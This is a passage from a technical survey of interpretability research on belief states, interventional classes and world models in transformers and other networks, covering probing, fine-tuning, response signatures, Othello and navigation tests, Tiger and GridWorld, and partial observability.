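where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

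Suppose the observer starts with no idea of the position. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After seeing 1 and then 0, the observer gives even odds that the next symbol is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next symbol is 0 with probability 0.5 in both cases, but the symbol after that is 0 with probability 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

Histories with the same belief state lead to the same forecast for the whole future. In a language model, the researcher can intervene by adding text to the prompt, then record the model's next prediction. If the model predicts as well as possible, histories with the same belief state give the same predictions after any added text that the process could produce, so they belong to the same interventional class. Histories with different belief states belong to different classes unless all their forecasts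 agree.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next symbol and looked for belief states in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. They calculated the correct belief state for every input and fitted a linear map from the activations to the beliefs. For one process with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle, and the map reproduced this fractal from the 64 activations at the final layer. The map still reproduced the fractal when they fitted it on a fifth of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone didn't produce the fractal.

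Another process emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. The network was trained only to make that forecast, but it still represented these belief states differently. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95 per cent of the variance in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-symbol forecasts explained 31 per cent.

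Shai and colleagues found this pattern when they combined the activations of all the layers, but not in the final layer alone. In a transformer, later positions can also use activations from earlier layers. A researcher who took only the final layer as the internal state could therefore put histories with different futures in the same class.

These linear maps are probes, so they don't show whether the networks used the belief states.

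#### Later work on belief states

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studied how transformers calculate these beliefs. The formula above takes one symbol at a time, but attention heads process many positions in parallel. Piotrowski and colleagues modified the equations for optimal prediction to allow for this, and the modified equations predicted the heads' attention patterns and the intermediate shapes in the activations.

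*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) considers worlds made of independent parts. For example, a belief about the robot's box could consist of a probability for each of the eight kinds, but if colour, weight and magnetism are independent given everything seen so far, three probabilities contain the same information. The paper's hypothesis is that a transformer keeps its belief about each part in a separate subspace, perpendicular to the others. If so, a network could store reusable properties such as "red" even though its interventional classes describe whole boxes.

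Some evidence also comes from more realistic text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text that had been steered, as it was generated, by a hidden variable with eight states. A linear map recovered a noisy version of the correct belief state from the model's activations. But the share of variance explained was only about 0.08 higher than for a control model, a difference the paper attributes to the trained model's knowledge of how one state limits the next. After a long enough passage in one state, the correct belief is nearly certain, so a model that only recognises the current state can already approximate that belief well.

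### Distinctions that a network stops acting on

Li and colleagues tested whether transformers used information about a hidden state, as well as whether they represented it. They trained small transformers on a hidden Markov process, trained them further on a task that ignored part of the hidden state, and examined how the transformers' representation of that part had changed.

In the main world, the hidden state consists of a task variable and a nuisance variable, which each have three values and change independently. Each of the six symbols combines a reading of the task variable, which is right 85 per cent of the time, with a plus or minus sign that depends on the nuisance variable. At occasional query marks, the network must choose a symbol, and it earns a point if that symbol's reading matches the true value of the task variable. The sign doesn't affect the score, so two symbols with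 the same reading are equally good choices.

If $b$ is the belief state, the expected rewards for the possible choices are $Mb$ for some fixed matrix $M$. The task therefore gives the network no reason to distinguish two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ if

$$M(b - b') = 0.$$

Li and colleagues could work out all such pairs from the design of the world, before they trained any network.

Some information that does not affect the reward also does not affect the forecast for the next symbol. One nuisance value produces a plus 95 per cent of the time, another produces a minus 95 per cent of the time, and a third, neutral value produces either sign equally often. An observer who is certain of the neutral value expects a plus with probability 0.5, and so does an observer who gives even odds to the other two values. If a plus then appears, the first observer still expects another with probability 0.5, but the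 second now expects another with probability 0.81. The medium-weight box and the box of unknown weight differed in the same way.

#### Twin histories

To measure the network's use of the nuisance variable, Li and colleagues gave it twin histories, which had the same task readings but different signs. The correct beliefs about the task variable are the same for both twins, so any difference in the network's answers comes from the nuisance variable. This tests interventional equivalence with one intervention, the query mark, and one outcome, the network's answer.

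They reported three measures, each as a fraction of its value before the further training:

- Representation is how well a newly fitted linear probe recovers the ignored part of the belief state.
- Use is how much the network's answer probabilities differ between twins, compared on a logarithmic scale.
- Variance share is how much of the variation in the activations comes from the ignored part.

In one check, Li and colleagues shrank the ignored part of a network's activations to a tenth of its size and adjusted the next weights to compensate. The variance share changed by a factor of 20 to 100, while the other two measures stayed the same. Probes that penalise large weights can make shrunken information look lost. When Li and colleagues shrank an exact copy of the beliefs to 3 per cent of its size, an ordinary linear fit still explained 95 per cent of the variance in the ignored part, but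 a penalised fit explained only 14 per cent.

#### Equal rewards, different classes

The main comparison is between two kinds of further training. In anchored reinforcement learning, the network receives a reward for its answers minus a penalty for departing from the original model. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, e^{q_a/\beta},$$

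where $h$ is the history, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $q_a$ is the expected reward for answer $a$. The formula multiplies two equally good answers by the same factor. If the original model gave them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the new policy still prefers one to the other by four to one. The original preference depended on the nuisance variable, so the network has to keep using that variable.

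In supervised fine-tuning, the network instead copies the answers of a demonstrator who knows the task variable. When symbols are equally good, the demonstrator ignores the signs in the history when choosing between them. Nothing in this training preserves the original preference.

The table compares networks that earned almost the same reward. It divides representation into the part that affects the next-symbol prediction and the part that doesn't.

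| Measure | Anchored reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.691 | 0.693 |
| Representation, part that affects the next forecast | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Representation, part that doesn't | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Use | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Variance share | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The fine-tuned network described earlier hardly uses some information that a probe can still recover. A distinction can therefore remain decodable after it is no longer part of the classes the network acts on. This change cannot be detected from the reward, which was the same for both networks.

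Under a strict criterion, any remaining difference in the answers separates two twins, so a researcher can merge them only by allowing a margin. The fine-tuned network still forecasts ordinary symbols, and its forecasts responded to the difference between twins 56 per cent as strongly as before fine-tuning. A researcher who also recorded the forecasts might therefore separate twins that would merge on the answers alone.

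#### Other kinds of further training

Reinforcement learning without the anchor also reduced use, to between 53 and 67 per cent. The networks came to favour one of the two equally good symbols for each task value, regardless of the history, but the part that affects the next forecast remained 97 per cent as decodable as before. Li and colleagues found actual erasure only when they trained for ten times as long with strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks any weight that the training objective doesn't maintain. Even then, training erased only information that neither the task nor the next-symbol forecast needed.

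They also edited internal states directly, using recurrent networks, which carry a single state from one symbol to the next. They replaced the nuisance information in one twin's state, which doesn't affect the next forecast, with the other twin's, and recorded the later forecasts. Before further training, this changed the later forecasts by the amount expected from the exact belief calculation. After supervised fine-tuning, the same replacement had about 1 per cent of its earlier effect, although a probe could still recover roughly half of the nuisance information.

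Anchored training also rotated the nuisance information in the activations by between 20 and 77 degrees, so a probe fitted before this training no longer worked, while a newly fitted one did. An overseer relying on the old probe might conclude that the network had lost information it was still using.

The experiments on language models were narrower. Li and colleagues first tested three pairs of Qwen models, each with a base model and a further-trained version, on streams of symbols from processes they had never seen. The best linear fit to the belief state differed by at most 0.05 within each pair. They then used reinforcement learning to train two of the base models on a version of the task written in letters. Training without the anchor made the preference between equally good letters ten to twenty times stronger on the log-odds scale, whereas in the small transformers this preference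 had largely stopped depending on the history. Adding the anchor returned the language models' preference to its original strength.

Li and colleagues didn't try supervised fine-tuning in this language-model task, so the clearest case of a distinction that can be decoded from a network but that the network hardly uses comes from small networks in artificial worlds. Within those worlds the evidence is strong. All 48 supervised runs in the other worlds and architectures showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues also fixed their criteria before each batch of runs and reported two predictions that were wrong.

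### Response signatures in language models

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, measured response signatures in ordinary language models. They ran a model to the end of a prompt, saved its internal state, and only then chose what to ask next, so the saved state couldn't contain information about the question. They called each possible question or instruction an operation and recorded the model's output distribution for each one.

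For example, two short programs may leave the same value in a register (a storage slot for a number) but lead to different answers after another instruction. A probe for the current value would not distinguish the two internal states, but their signatures would differ. Ma and colleagues built pairs like this, along with groups of prompts that describe the same situation in different words and should have matching signatures.

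The detailed tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, with prompts about logical proofs, the state of a program, and relations between objects. The training set had 10,600 prompts and the test set had 3,020. Each of the three subjects had 16 operations for training and four held back for testing.

#### One code or many

They then asked how one could compress an internal state and still reproduce its signature. They compared four kinds of compression:

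- A shared code is the same for every operation.
- Local codes are separate codes for different operations.
- A mixture switches between several codes, depending on the operation.
- A distributed code spreads the information over 16 components.

The score is a description length, measured in nats. Encoding an outcome that a model gave probability $p$ takes $-\ln p$ nats, so better predictions give shorter descriptions. To prevent a code from benefiting by memorising the data, Ma and colleagues divided the data into 20 blocks and encoded each block with a model trained only on earlier ones. They also added a penalty for complexity. The table shows the results and the average distortion, which is the difference between the original and reconstructed signatures.

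| Code | Description length, Qwen | Distortion, Qwen | Description length, Llama | Distortion, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.292 | 0.341 | 1.187 | 0.328 |
| Local | 1.508 | 0.343 | 1.481 | 0.331 |
| Mixture | 1.672 | 0.349 | 1.594 | 0.336 |
| Distributed | 1.981 | 0.352 | 1.863 | 0.339 |

The shared code's description length was shorter than the local codes' by 0.216 nats on Qwen (95 per cent interval 0.161 to 0.278) and 0.294 nats on Llama (0.208 to 0.391). If better predictions accounted for the whole difference, the shared code would assign the actual outcomes about 24 per cent more probability on Qwen and 34 per cent more on Llama. But some of the difference may come from the complexity penalty, whose size is hard to reconstruct. At the stated rate of 0.02 for each of a code's 64 dimensions, the penalty would be 1.28 nats, more than the shared code's entire description length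 on Llama, so the published totals must use some further scaling.

#### How good the reconstructions are

The distortion is an average of Jensen–Shannon divergences. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = (P + Q)/2$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(P) + H(Q)\right],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum when they have no outcomes in common. The maximum is $\ln 2$, or 0.693, in nats, and 1 in bits.

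Ma and colleagues give their description lengths in nats but don't specify a unit for the distortion. The distortion of 0.341 is 49 per cent of the maximum if it is also in nats, and 34 per cent if it is in bits.

For comparison, the divergence between a light box's response to a push and a heavy box's in the robot example is 0.275 nats, or 0.397 bits. The average distortion between original and reconstructed responses is larger than this if it is measured in nats, and slightly smaller if it is measured in bits. An error of this size could merge many states that the definition treats as distinct.

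The four codes have almost the same distortion, so comparing them is still fair. The comparison supports the claim that a shared code is the most compact of the four at this level of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the code preserves the interventional classes.

#### Transplants and blocked routes

A compressed code might predict a model's responses even if the model uses different information. To test this, Ma and colleagues inserted the code from one prompt into the model's run on another. When the two prompts describe different chains of objects, a successful insertion changes the answer about the relation in question without changing unrelated answers or bringing in names from the first prompt.

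With the shared code, 91 per cent of transplants produced the intended change, compared with 72 per cent for the local codes. The shared code also preserved 88 per cent of the unrelated information, compared with 75 per cent, and avoided unwanted copying in 85 per cent of transplants, compared with 66 per cent. Ma and colleagues average these three scores, but the rate of intended changes is more informative, because a transplant that had no effect would score 1 on the other two measures and so at least 0.67 overall. That is higher than the average for the mixture (0.64) or for shared codes from randomly chosen prompts (0.53).

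They also looked for the routes by which the code affects later processing. If an effect has size $\Delta_{\text{total}}$ normally and $\Delta_{\text{blocked}}$ when they block a route, the share that depends on the route is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{total}} - \Delta_{\text{blocked}}}{\Delta_{\text{total}}}.$$

The average was 0.749 for 25 routes associated with the code, and 0.150 for 25 other routes matched for length, activation size and similar features. This is good evidence that the model uses information along the routes associated with the code. The estimate could be too low if other routes compensate when one is blocked.

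#### Networks with a known organisation

To check whether their method favours the shared code regardless of the network, Ma and colleagues built 16 small transformers, four with each kind of organisation. The method identified 14 correctly but classified one local network as shared and another as a mixture. The rate of false "shared" classifications was therefore 1 in 12, or 8.3 per cent, above their target of less than 5 per cent. Twelve networks were too few to establish such a low rate, since even with no errors the 95 per cent upper confidence bound would have been 22 per cent.

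The method recognised only two of the four local networks, and the local code was the closest competitor to the shared code in both language models. Its result for the language models is therefore less certain than one would expect from its score of 14 out of 16.

### Comparing whole networks

A researcher may also want to know whether two networks work the same way, so that an explanation of one applies to the other. Sun and Toneva (2026) test this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* without first explaining either network. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

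Their method creates variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. "Close" means that a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other with little error. After $n$ rounds with two checks each, $s$ is the number of checks in which the network's own variant was at least as close, and the score, called congruity, is

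$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the activations don't distinguish the two networks, about half of the checks favour the network's own variant, so $s/n$ and the score are both about 1. If every check favours the network's own variant, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the congruity score on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four procedures based on sorting and two based on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures but 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

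They then tested language models on sentences like the earlier one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. Previous research had found that GPT-2 models use one mechanism for this task and Pythia models use another. Average congruity within the two families was 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. The result held across Pythia models of very different sizes, and Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could study a small model in place of a large one. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and the reasons are still unclear.

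This method is meant to detect differences that response signatures may miss. All 600 number-checking networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, whether they sorted or counted. If researchers recorded only the networks' answers, the signatures would mostly be the same, and they would have to edit the activations to tell sorting from counting. But congruity is a single score for a pair of networks, so it doesn't show which internal states of one correspond to which of the other. Response signatures could show this, because researchers can compare them across networks.

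Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, group inputs instead of internal states. Two inputs have the same type if, in every context in a chosen set, the model's behaviour on them is the same for a chosen purpose. Park and Choi suspect that a model handles inputs of one type with a shared internal component, so training on some of them also changes its answers to the others.

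To test this, Park and Choi taught language models a broad rule about remainders in division while withholding one subgroup of examples. The models often extended the rule to the subgroup. They then taught the models that the subgroup was an exception, while continuing to train them on the earlier examples. The models often changed answers that should have stayed the same. This would be expected if the inputs share a component, but the experiment measured only behaviour. As Park and Choi acknowledge, finding the component would require analysing and altering the model's internal states.

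### Estimated classes and ensembles

Among these studies, only Ma and colleagues measure how internal states respond to a range of interventions and use those responses to decide which states are alike. Their study comes closest to estimating interventional classes directly, though it produces a compressed code rather than a list of classes and covers only the chosen operations.

Shai et al. and Li et al. already knew which histories should be equivalent. They tested whether a trained network represents or uses that partition, which is easier than discovering an unknown partition. Their method can't be used on an ordinary language model, because nobody can calculate the correct belief state for everyday text. Sun and Toneva don't divide a network's states into classes.

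None of the studies uses an ensemble to find out which states are uncertain. Li and colleagues average over several separately trained networks, but differences between those networks show how much training results vary, not how uncertain a researcher should be about a particular state in one network.

Ma and colleagues come closer to using an ensemble, because they fit each kind of code to the same language model from five random starting points. They use the repeated fits to calculate how reliable the average scores are. Comparing the five reconstructed signatures for each state could also provide a measure of uncertainty for that state.

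An ensemble wouldn't be needed for the operations already run, because the measured signatures of the 3,020 test prompts could be compared without compression. Comparing every pair would take about 4.6 million comparisons, or fewer if only prompts on the same subject were compared. An ensemble would be useful for operations that hadn't been run.

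## What goes wrong when few actions are available

If the robot can look and push but has no magnet, its eight kinds of internal state form only four classes. Suppose a researcher trains five predictors on thousands of trials. For a red, light box, all five predict that the robot will see red and that a push will move the box with probability close to 0.9, whether or not the box is magnetic. The researcher therefore merges the magnetic and non-magnetic states, and more trials would only bring the five sets of predictions closer together.

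The predictors are right about looking and pushing, but their agreement is no evidence that they are right about any other action. Suppose they take a description of each action as input, such as the force the arm applies, and the researcher describes holding out a magnet as an action with no force. The box stayed where it was in every earlier trial without a push, so all five predictors will probably predict that it won't stick to the magnet, which is wrong for the magnetic boxes.

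When the robot gets a real magnet, each of the four classes splits in two. The researcher could have noticed before then that the internal states within a class differed, but the earlier trials don't show which differences will matter. Some differences come from the brightness of the room, and none of the robot's actions will ever reveal those.

The robot lacks a test here because it has no magnet, but it could also lack one for other reasons. It might have a magnet but never have held it out to a blue box. It might stop watching before an action's effects appear. Or the test might take several steps, and the robot might be unable to keep track of which step it has reached.

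### Actions tried in too few situations

If the robot has held out its magnet only to red boxes, its trials separate four classes of red box but only two of blue. The log then lacks coverage, which is one of the conditions for reading response signatures from it. A researcher can often detect this by counting how many times the robot tried each action in each situation, but may miss it without knowing which differences between situations matter.

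Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, studied a case like this in PokeWorld, a simulated arena where a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. Mass determines how much a push changes an object's speed. Stiffness mainly determines how high and how brief the peak in contact force is. Drag determines how quickly the object slows down after the finger lets go, according to

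$$|v(t)| = |v(0)|\,e^{-\gamma t},$$

where $v$ is the velocity and $\gamma$ is the drag. After 0.8 seconds of gliding, an object with the lowest drag in PokeWorld ($\gamma = 0.5$) still has 67 per cent of its speed, and one with the highest ($\gamma = 4$) has 4 per cent.

Tan and colleagues first trained a model to estimate drag directly from the sensor readings. It recovered drag almost exactly from recordings of free glides, but explained only 41 per cent of the variance in drag on recordings dominated by contact. The sensors were the same, but the contact recordings rarely included the part of the motion that reveals drag.

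They then trained networks to predict what would happen next in the arena, and fitted linear probes to the networks' internal states. One network received touch readings but predicted only its own later encodings of the scene, and a probe found no information about stiffness in its states. Probes explained 43 per cent of the variance in stiffness for a network that predicted touch without receiving it, and 50 per cent for one that both received and predicted it. Omitting touch from the predictions is like omitting it from the recorded outcomes in a response signature. Soft and stiff objects move in almost the same way after a push, so the remaining outcomes hardly distinguish them.

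Recordings of real robots gave a similar result. A probe explained 91 per cent of the variance in the current force for a network with random weights, and 88 per cent for one trained to predict force. For a network that received force readings but didn't have to predict them, the probe did worse than a constant guess, so training had made the force harder to read than it was with random weights.

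These are probe results, and the networks' forecasts sometimes disagreed with them. In the network that received and predicted everything, a probe explained only 12 per cent of the variance in drag on contact recordings, yet the glides the network forecast shortened with drag at almost exactly the true rate. Another network, which Tan and colleagues trained with extra targets that made drag easy to read, wrongly forecast that objects with more drag would glide further. The extra targets also made mass much easier to read, but they didn't reduce the network's error in forecasting the effect of a new push. Researchers therefore can't use a good probe reading as a substitute for trying the missing action.

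### Tests that stop too soon

How far ahead a network has to predict also affects what it learns. An object's velocity has little effect on the next image but a large effect on the image 16 steps later. In one PokeWorld comparison, a probe explained 30 per cent of the variance in velocity for networks trained to predict only one step ahead, and 64 per cent for networks also trained to predict 4 and 16 steps ahead.

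*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. Any column with space left is a legal move. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that chooses columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Two positions with different numbers of discs can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, until a column fills in one of them.

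They therefore designed two longer tests, based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The first checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The second uses the shortest continuations that distinguish two different states and checks how many the network gets right. They applied both tests to transformers they had trained on directions for journeys through Manhattan.

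| Training routes | Legal next turn | Same-state score | Different-state score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest paths and the one trained on random walks look equally good on the usual test, which checks the next turn. But the shortest-path network missed 80 per cent of the continuations that should have separated different states, and it usually failed to reach the destination when a detour forced it off its route. Random walks include turns that shortest paths leave out, so they cover more actions from each place. However, the random-walk network was also much larger and had about thirty times as many training routes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

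The scores also depend on how probable a continuation must be to count as allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes such thresholds as sensitive and instead checks networks with adversarial sequences, which require no such threshold.

#### States with the same legal moves

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested directly whether networks merge states that allow the same next moves. They trained five kinds of network to predict moves in the board game Othello, then made 100 small data sets. For each data set, they drew positions at random, labelled each distinct board 0 or 1 at random, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network. They then compared the copies' labels on the same held-out positions. If a network treats two boards as unrelated, their labels should differ in about half of the copies,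 which gives a score of 1. If it merges them, their labels should always match, which gives a score of 0.

The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. All five kinds of network scored lower on the pairs with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to predict the whole board, it often predicted a wrong board that had the right legal moves.

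This suggests that the networks partly merge boards with the same legal moves. The merging is far from complete, because complete merging would bring the scores close to 0. Boards with the same legal moves may also have more pieces in common, which could explain some of the gap. The networks also retained information about the rest of the board. When Vafa and colleagues labelled every position in each game by which colour had more pieces, the pretrained transformer learned to predict this with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for a transformer without pretraining. The merging is better described as a tendency in how the networks generalise from a few examples.

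In the same study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but after fine-tuning on gravitational forces, its answers implied a different and wrong law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. The orbits don't contain all the information needed to calculate the forces. A small planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the path doesn't show whether the planet is light or heavy. The researchers therefore supplied two true forces for each test orbit, enough to work out the effect of the masses. The transformer still failed, so the missing masses can't fully explain its errors.

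### Observers with too little memory

Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, asks which situations an observer with limited memory can tell apart. The tests are finite-state controllers with at most $m$ nodes. Each node specifies an action, or probabilities for several actions, and the next observation determines which node comes next. A controller can therefore react to events, for example by pushing a box a second time only if the first push failed.

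For a family of controllers $\Pi$ and a time limit of $T$ steps, the distance between two histories of the same length is

$$d^{\Pi}(h, h') = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} W_1\big(P^\pi(\text{later observations} \mid h),\; P^\pi(\text{later observations} \mid h')\big).$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change in outcomes that turns one distribution into the other. Two histories are equivalent if their distance is 0. Nixon proves that, as with interventional classes, the resulting partition has the fewest classes of any partition that preserves every distribution of observations the controllers can produce. It is unique apart from the names of the classes, and a larger family of controllers can only split its classes further.

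In one of Nixon's examples, two histories lead to different observations only if the controller takes actions A and B in a particular order. A deterministic controller with one node and no clock must always take A or always take B, so the observations never differ. If it instead tosses a coin at each step, it takes the actions in the right order a quarter of the time and can distinguish the two histories. Both actions are available, but a controller without memory or a clock can't reliably take them in order.

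#### Tiger and GridWorld

Nixon's main example is Tiger, a standard planning problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening gives a hint about which door, and opening a door restarts the game with the tiger placed at random. A four-step game has 31 possible histories of zero to four hints. One-node controllers without a clock divide these histories into 11 classes. If such a controller ever listens, it always listens, so only the numbers of left and right hints matter, not their order.

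If the controller has a second node or a clock, there are 16 classes. It can then open a door first and listen second, in which case only the second hint is informative, so "left, right" and "right, left" point to different doors.

The exact partition into these 16 classes compresses the histories very little, because it merges only those after which no further test is possible. Each of the 15 histories with fewer than four hints has its own class, and the 16 complete histories share the last one. The same thing happens in GridWorld, where an agent moves around a small grid and gets one of four observations at each step. The 85 histories of up to three observations form 22 classes, one for each of the 21 shorter histories and one for all the complete ones.

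Allowing a tolerance gives fewer classes. At a tolerance of 1, the 85 GridWorld histories form four classes. An agent that used these classes to choose among five controllers still found one as good as the best.

#### What the value bound leaves out

If no two histories in a class are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, Nixon's bound on the loss from using classes in place of histories is

$$|V - \tilde{V}| \le L_R\,T\,\varepsilon,$$

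where $V$ and $\tilde{V}$ are a controller's expected total rewards with the full histories and with the classes. The constant $L_R$ limits how much the expected reward can differ between two histories for each unit of difference in their later observations. Each step can therefore contribute an error of at most $L_R\,\varepsilon$, and there are $T$ steps. With $L_R = 1$, three steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss is at most 0.3.

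The usual rewards in Tiger are $-1$ for listening, $10$ for opening the safe door and $-100$ for opening the other. Nixon sets $L_R$ to 110, the difference between the best and worst rewards, and describes the resulting bound as vacuous. In fact, no finite $L_R$ can account for the rewards in this game, because expected rewards can differ even when later observations have the same distribution. In the usual version, a hint is right 85 per cent of the time. If a controller hears the tiger on the left and opens the left door, its expected reward is $0.15 \times 10 - 0.85 \times 100 = -83.5$. If it hears the tiger on the right and opens the left door, its expected reward is $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$. Opening the door restarts the game, so the later observations have the same distribution in both cases, although the expected rewards differ by 77.

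Nixon also proves that, for controllers with a clock, the exact partition preserves the value of any goal that depends only on recorded observations and actions. A researcher who cares about the tiger can therefore record the reward as an outcome.

In tests with the usual rewards, Nixon found that planning with the classes didn't reduce the reward earned. But these tests used fixed lists of actions that couldn't respond to hints. Opening a door blindly earns $-45$ on average and listening earns $-1$, so the best list consists only of listening, whatever the classes are.

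### Choosing the next intervention

A good test for a doubtful class gives different results depending on whether the class should be split. When the action is already available, disagreement within the ensemble can suggest where to try it. Nixon's results suggest that a few well-chosen tests may be enough to make most of the distinctions. Nixon selected controllers one at a time, always taking the one that added most to the distances between histories. In Tiger, five of the 147 controllers separated the histories as well as the whole family did, and in GridWorld three of 6,405 were enough. But Nixon had to calculate the results of every controller before choosing, so a researcher with a new network would still need a way to find the useful few.

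An ensemble can't select a magnet as a test unless someone has described one to it. Someone has to suspect that a hidden property exists and think of an action that would reveal it. *Tycho* reports how AI models do this in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player can write a program that predicts how the game works, test it against past moves and use it to plan.

To predict all future moves, the program must track every difference between histories that some sequence of moves could reveal. The current screen often isn't enough. For example, one game allows 50 moves and shows how many remain as a bar of 64 cells. After one move the bar shrinks to 63 cells, which would fit any starting allowance from 43 to 127 moves. After the second it shrinks to 61, which narrows the range to between 43 and 51.

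In another game, the system's program modelled every piston as extending downwards. A search of all 6,888 positions reachable in the program found no solution. The system then tried a rule in which each piston extends away from the surface that supports it. The two rules predicted different pictures after the first move of the shortest plan under the new rule, so that move also tested the rule. The resulting picture matched the new rule's prediction. A later move confirmed that a piston could carry a piece through a barrier, and the system finished the level in 45 moves, compared with a human baseline of 132.

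A program can predict moves accurately without identifying the goal. In a third game, the system's program reproduced the observed moves exactly, but none of them had revealed the goal. The system tried several guesses and made 314 moves without completing a level.

Across all 25 public games, an arrangement that automatically repaired the program after failed predictions was correct on 88 per cent of the tested predictions made before each move. When the player decided when to ask for repairs, the figure was only 16 per cent, but that arrangement scored higher, with 88.5 out of 100 against 83.1. With newer models, every arrangement averaged at least 98.7, even without a program. The remaining differences were in the number of moves. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, needed 12 to 14 per cent fewer moves with automatic repair than with any other arrangement.

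These results show that current AI systems can choose informative tests in small, deterministic worlds. However, the programs describe the game rather than the network playing it, so to split a network's interventional classes, a researcher would have to apply the same procedure to the network's saved internal states.

### When a merge is harmless

Merging two states does no harm if nobody who relies on the classes will ever use an action that separates them. For example, a robot that sorts boxes by colour and moves them by hand can ignore magnetism while it does that job. If no possible action separates the states, merging them cannot harm any user.

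Reusing the classes with more actions can lead to poor predictions. Suppose the warehouse buys a magnetic crane and plans the crane's work using the robot's four classes. If half the boxes in each class are magnetic, the best forecast from the class is that the crane will lift a box with probability 0.5, although the true probability for each box is either 0 or 1.

Nixon gives a bound for this situation. If $\delta$ is the largest amount by which the new controllers increase the distance between any two histories, the possible loss rises from $L_R\,T\,\varepsilon$ to

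$$L_R\,T\,(\varepsilon + \delta).$$

For one use of the crane and a reward of one point, with $L_R = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1$, the possible loss is the whole reward. The actual loss may be much smaller. In ten-step Tiger, giving the one-node controllers a clock increased the distance between pairs of histories by up to 3.5. The bound then allows a loss of 35 points on a score with $L_R = 1$, although the best controller earned only 5 points and Nixon found no loss. Measuring $\delta$ also requires the new controllers, so a researcher can't use the bound to assess the risk from actions that nobody has thought of yet.

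Giving a language model a new tool can have the same effect as the crane. Suppose a researcher groups internal states by the answers the model gives in conversation and names one class "harmless request". If the developer later lets the model send emails, some states in that class may lead it to send one and others may not. A monitor that reads only the class can't tell these states apart, so the researcher should repeat the tests whenever the model gets a new tool.

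Comparing the states again after adding interventions takes less work if the researcher has kept the internal states, as in the experiments that saved a state before choosing what to ask. A researcher who kept only the class labels would have to collect the states again. New interventions can split old classes but never merge them, so only pairs within the same class need checking. For the robot's 800 states in four equal classes, that means 79,600 pairs instead of 319,600.

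## What goes wrong when part of the world is hidden

Even a researcher who can try every action many times may find the wrong classes if part of the world is hidden. Suppose a robot can tell a box's weight only from a label that isn't always in view. Its observations then don't reveal the whole state of the world, a condition called partial observability.

### Situations that look the same

At the first step, the robot sees a label that reads "light" or "heavy". By the second step, a conveyor has turned the box around and the robot sees a blank side. If the network builds its internal state from the latest image alone, light and heavy boxes lead to the same state. With equal numbers of each, a push from that state moves the box with probability 0.55. If the state also includes the label from the first step, light and heavy boxes lead to different states, and a push moves the box with probability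 0.9 from one and 0.2 from the other.

Researchers call the merging of such situations aliasing. *UniMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for robots, defines it as a case where two moments in a demonstration have nearly identical observations but different correct actions. In some tasks in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the scene looks much the same however many times the robot has repeated a movement, but the correct next action depends on the count.

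*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists three causes of aliasing: the observation lacks the relevant feature, the model compresses the feature away, or the model fails to combine the observation with its history. A researcher can narrow down the cause by finding the classes at both steps. If light and heavy boxes are already in one class while the label is in view, the network never encoded the weight. If they start in two classes and end in one, the network lost that information. A remembered weight can also become outdated, for example if someone swaps the box while its label is out of view.

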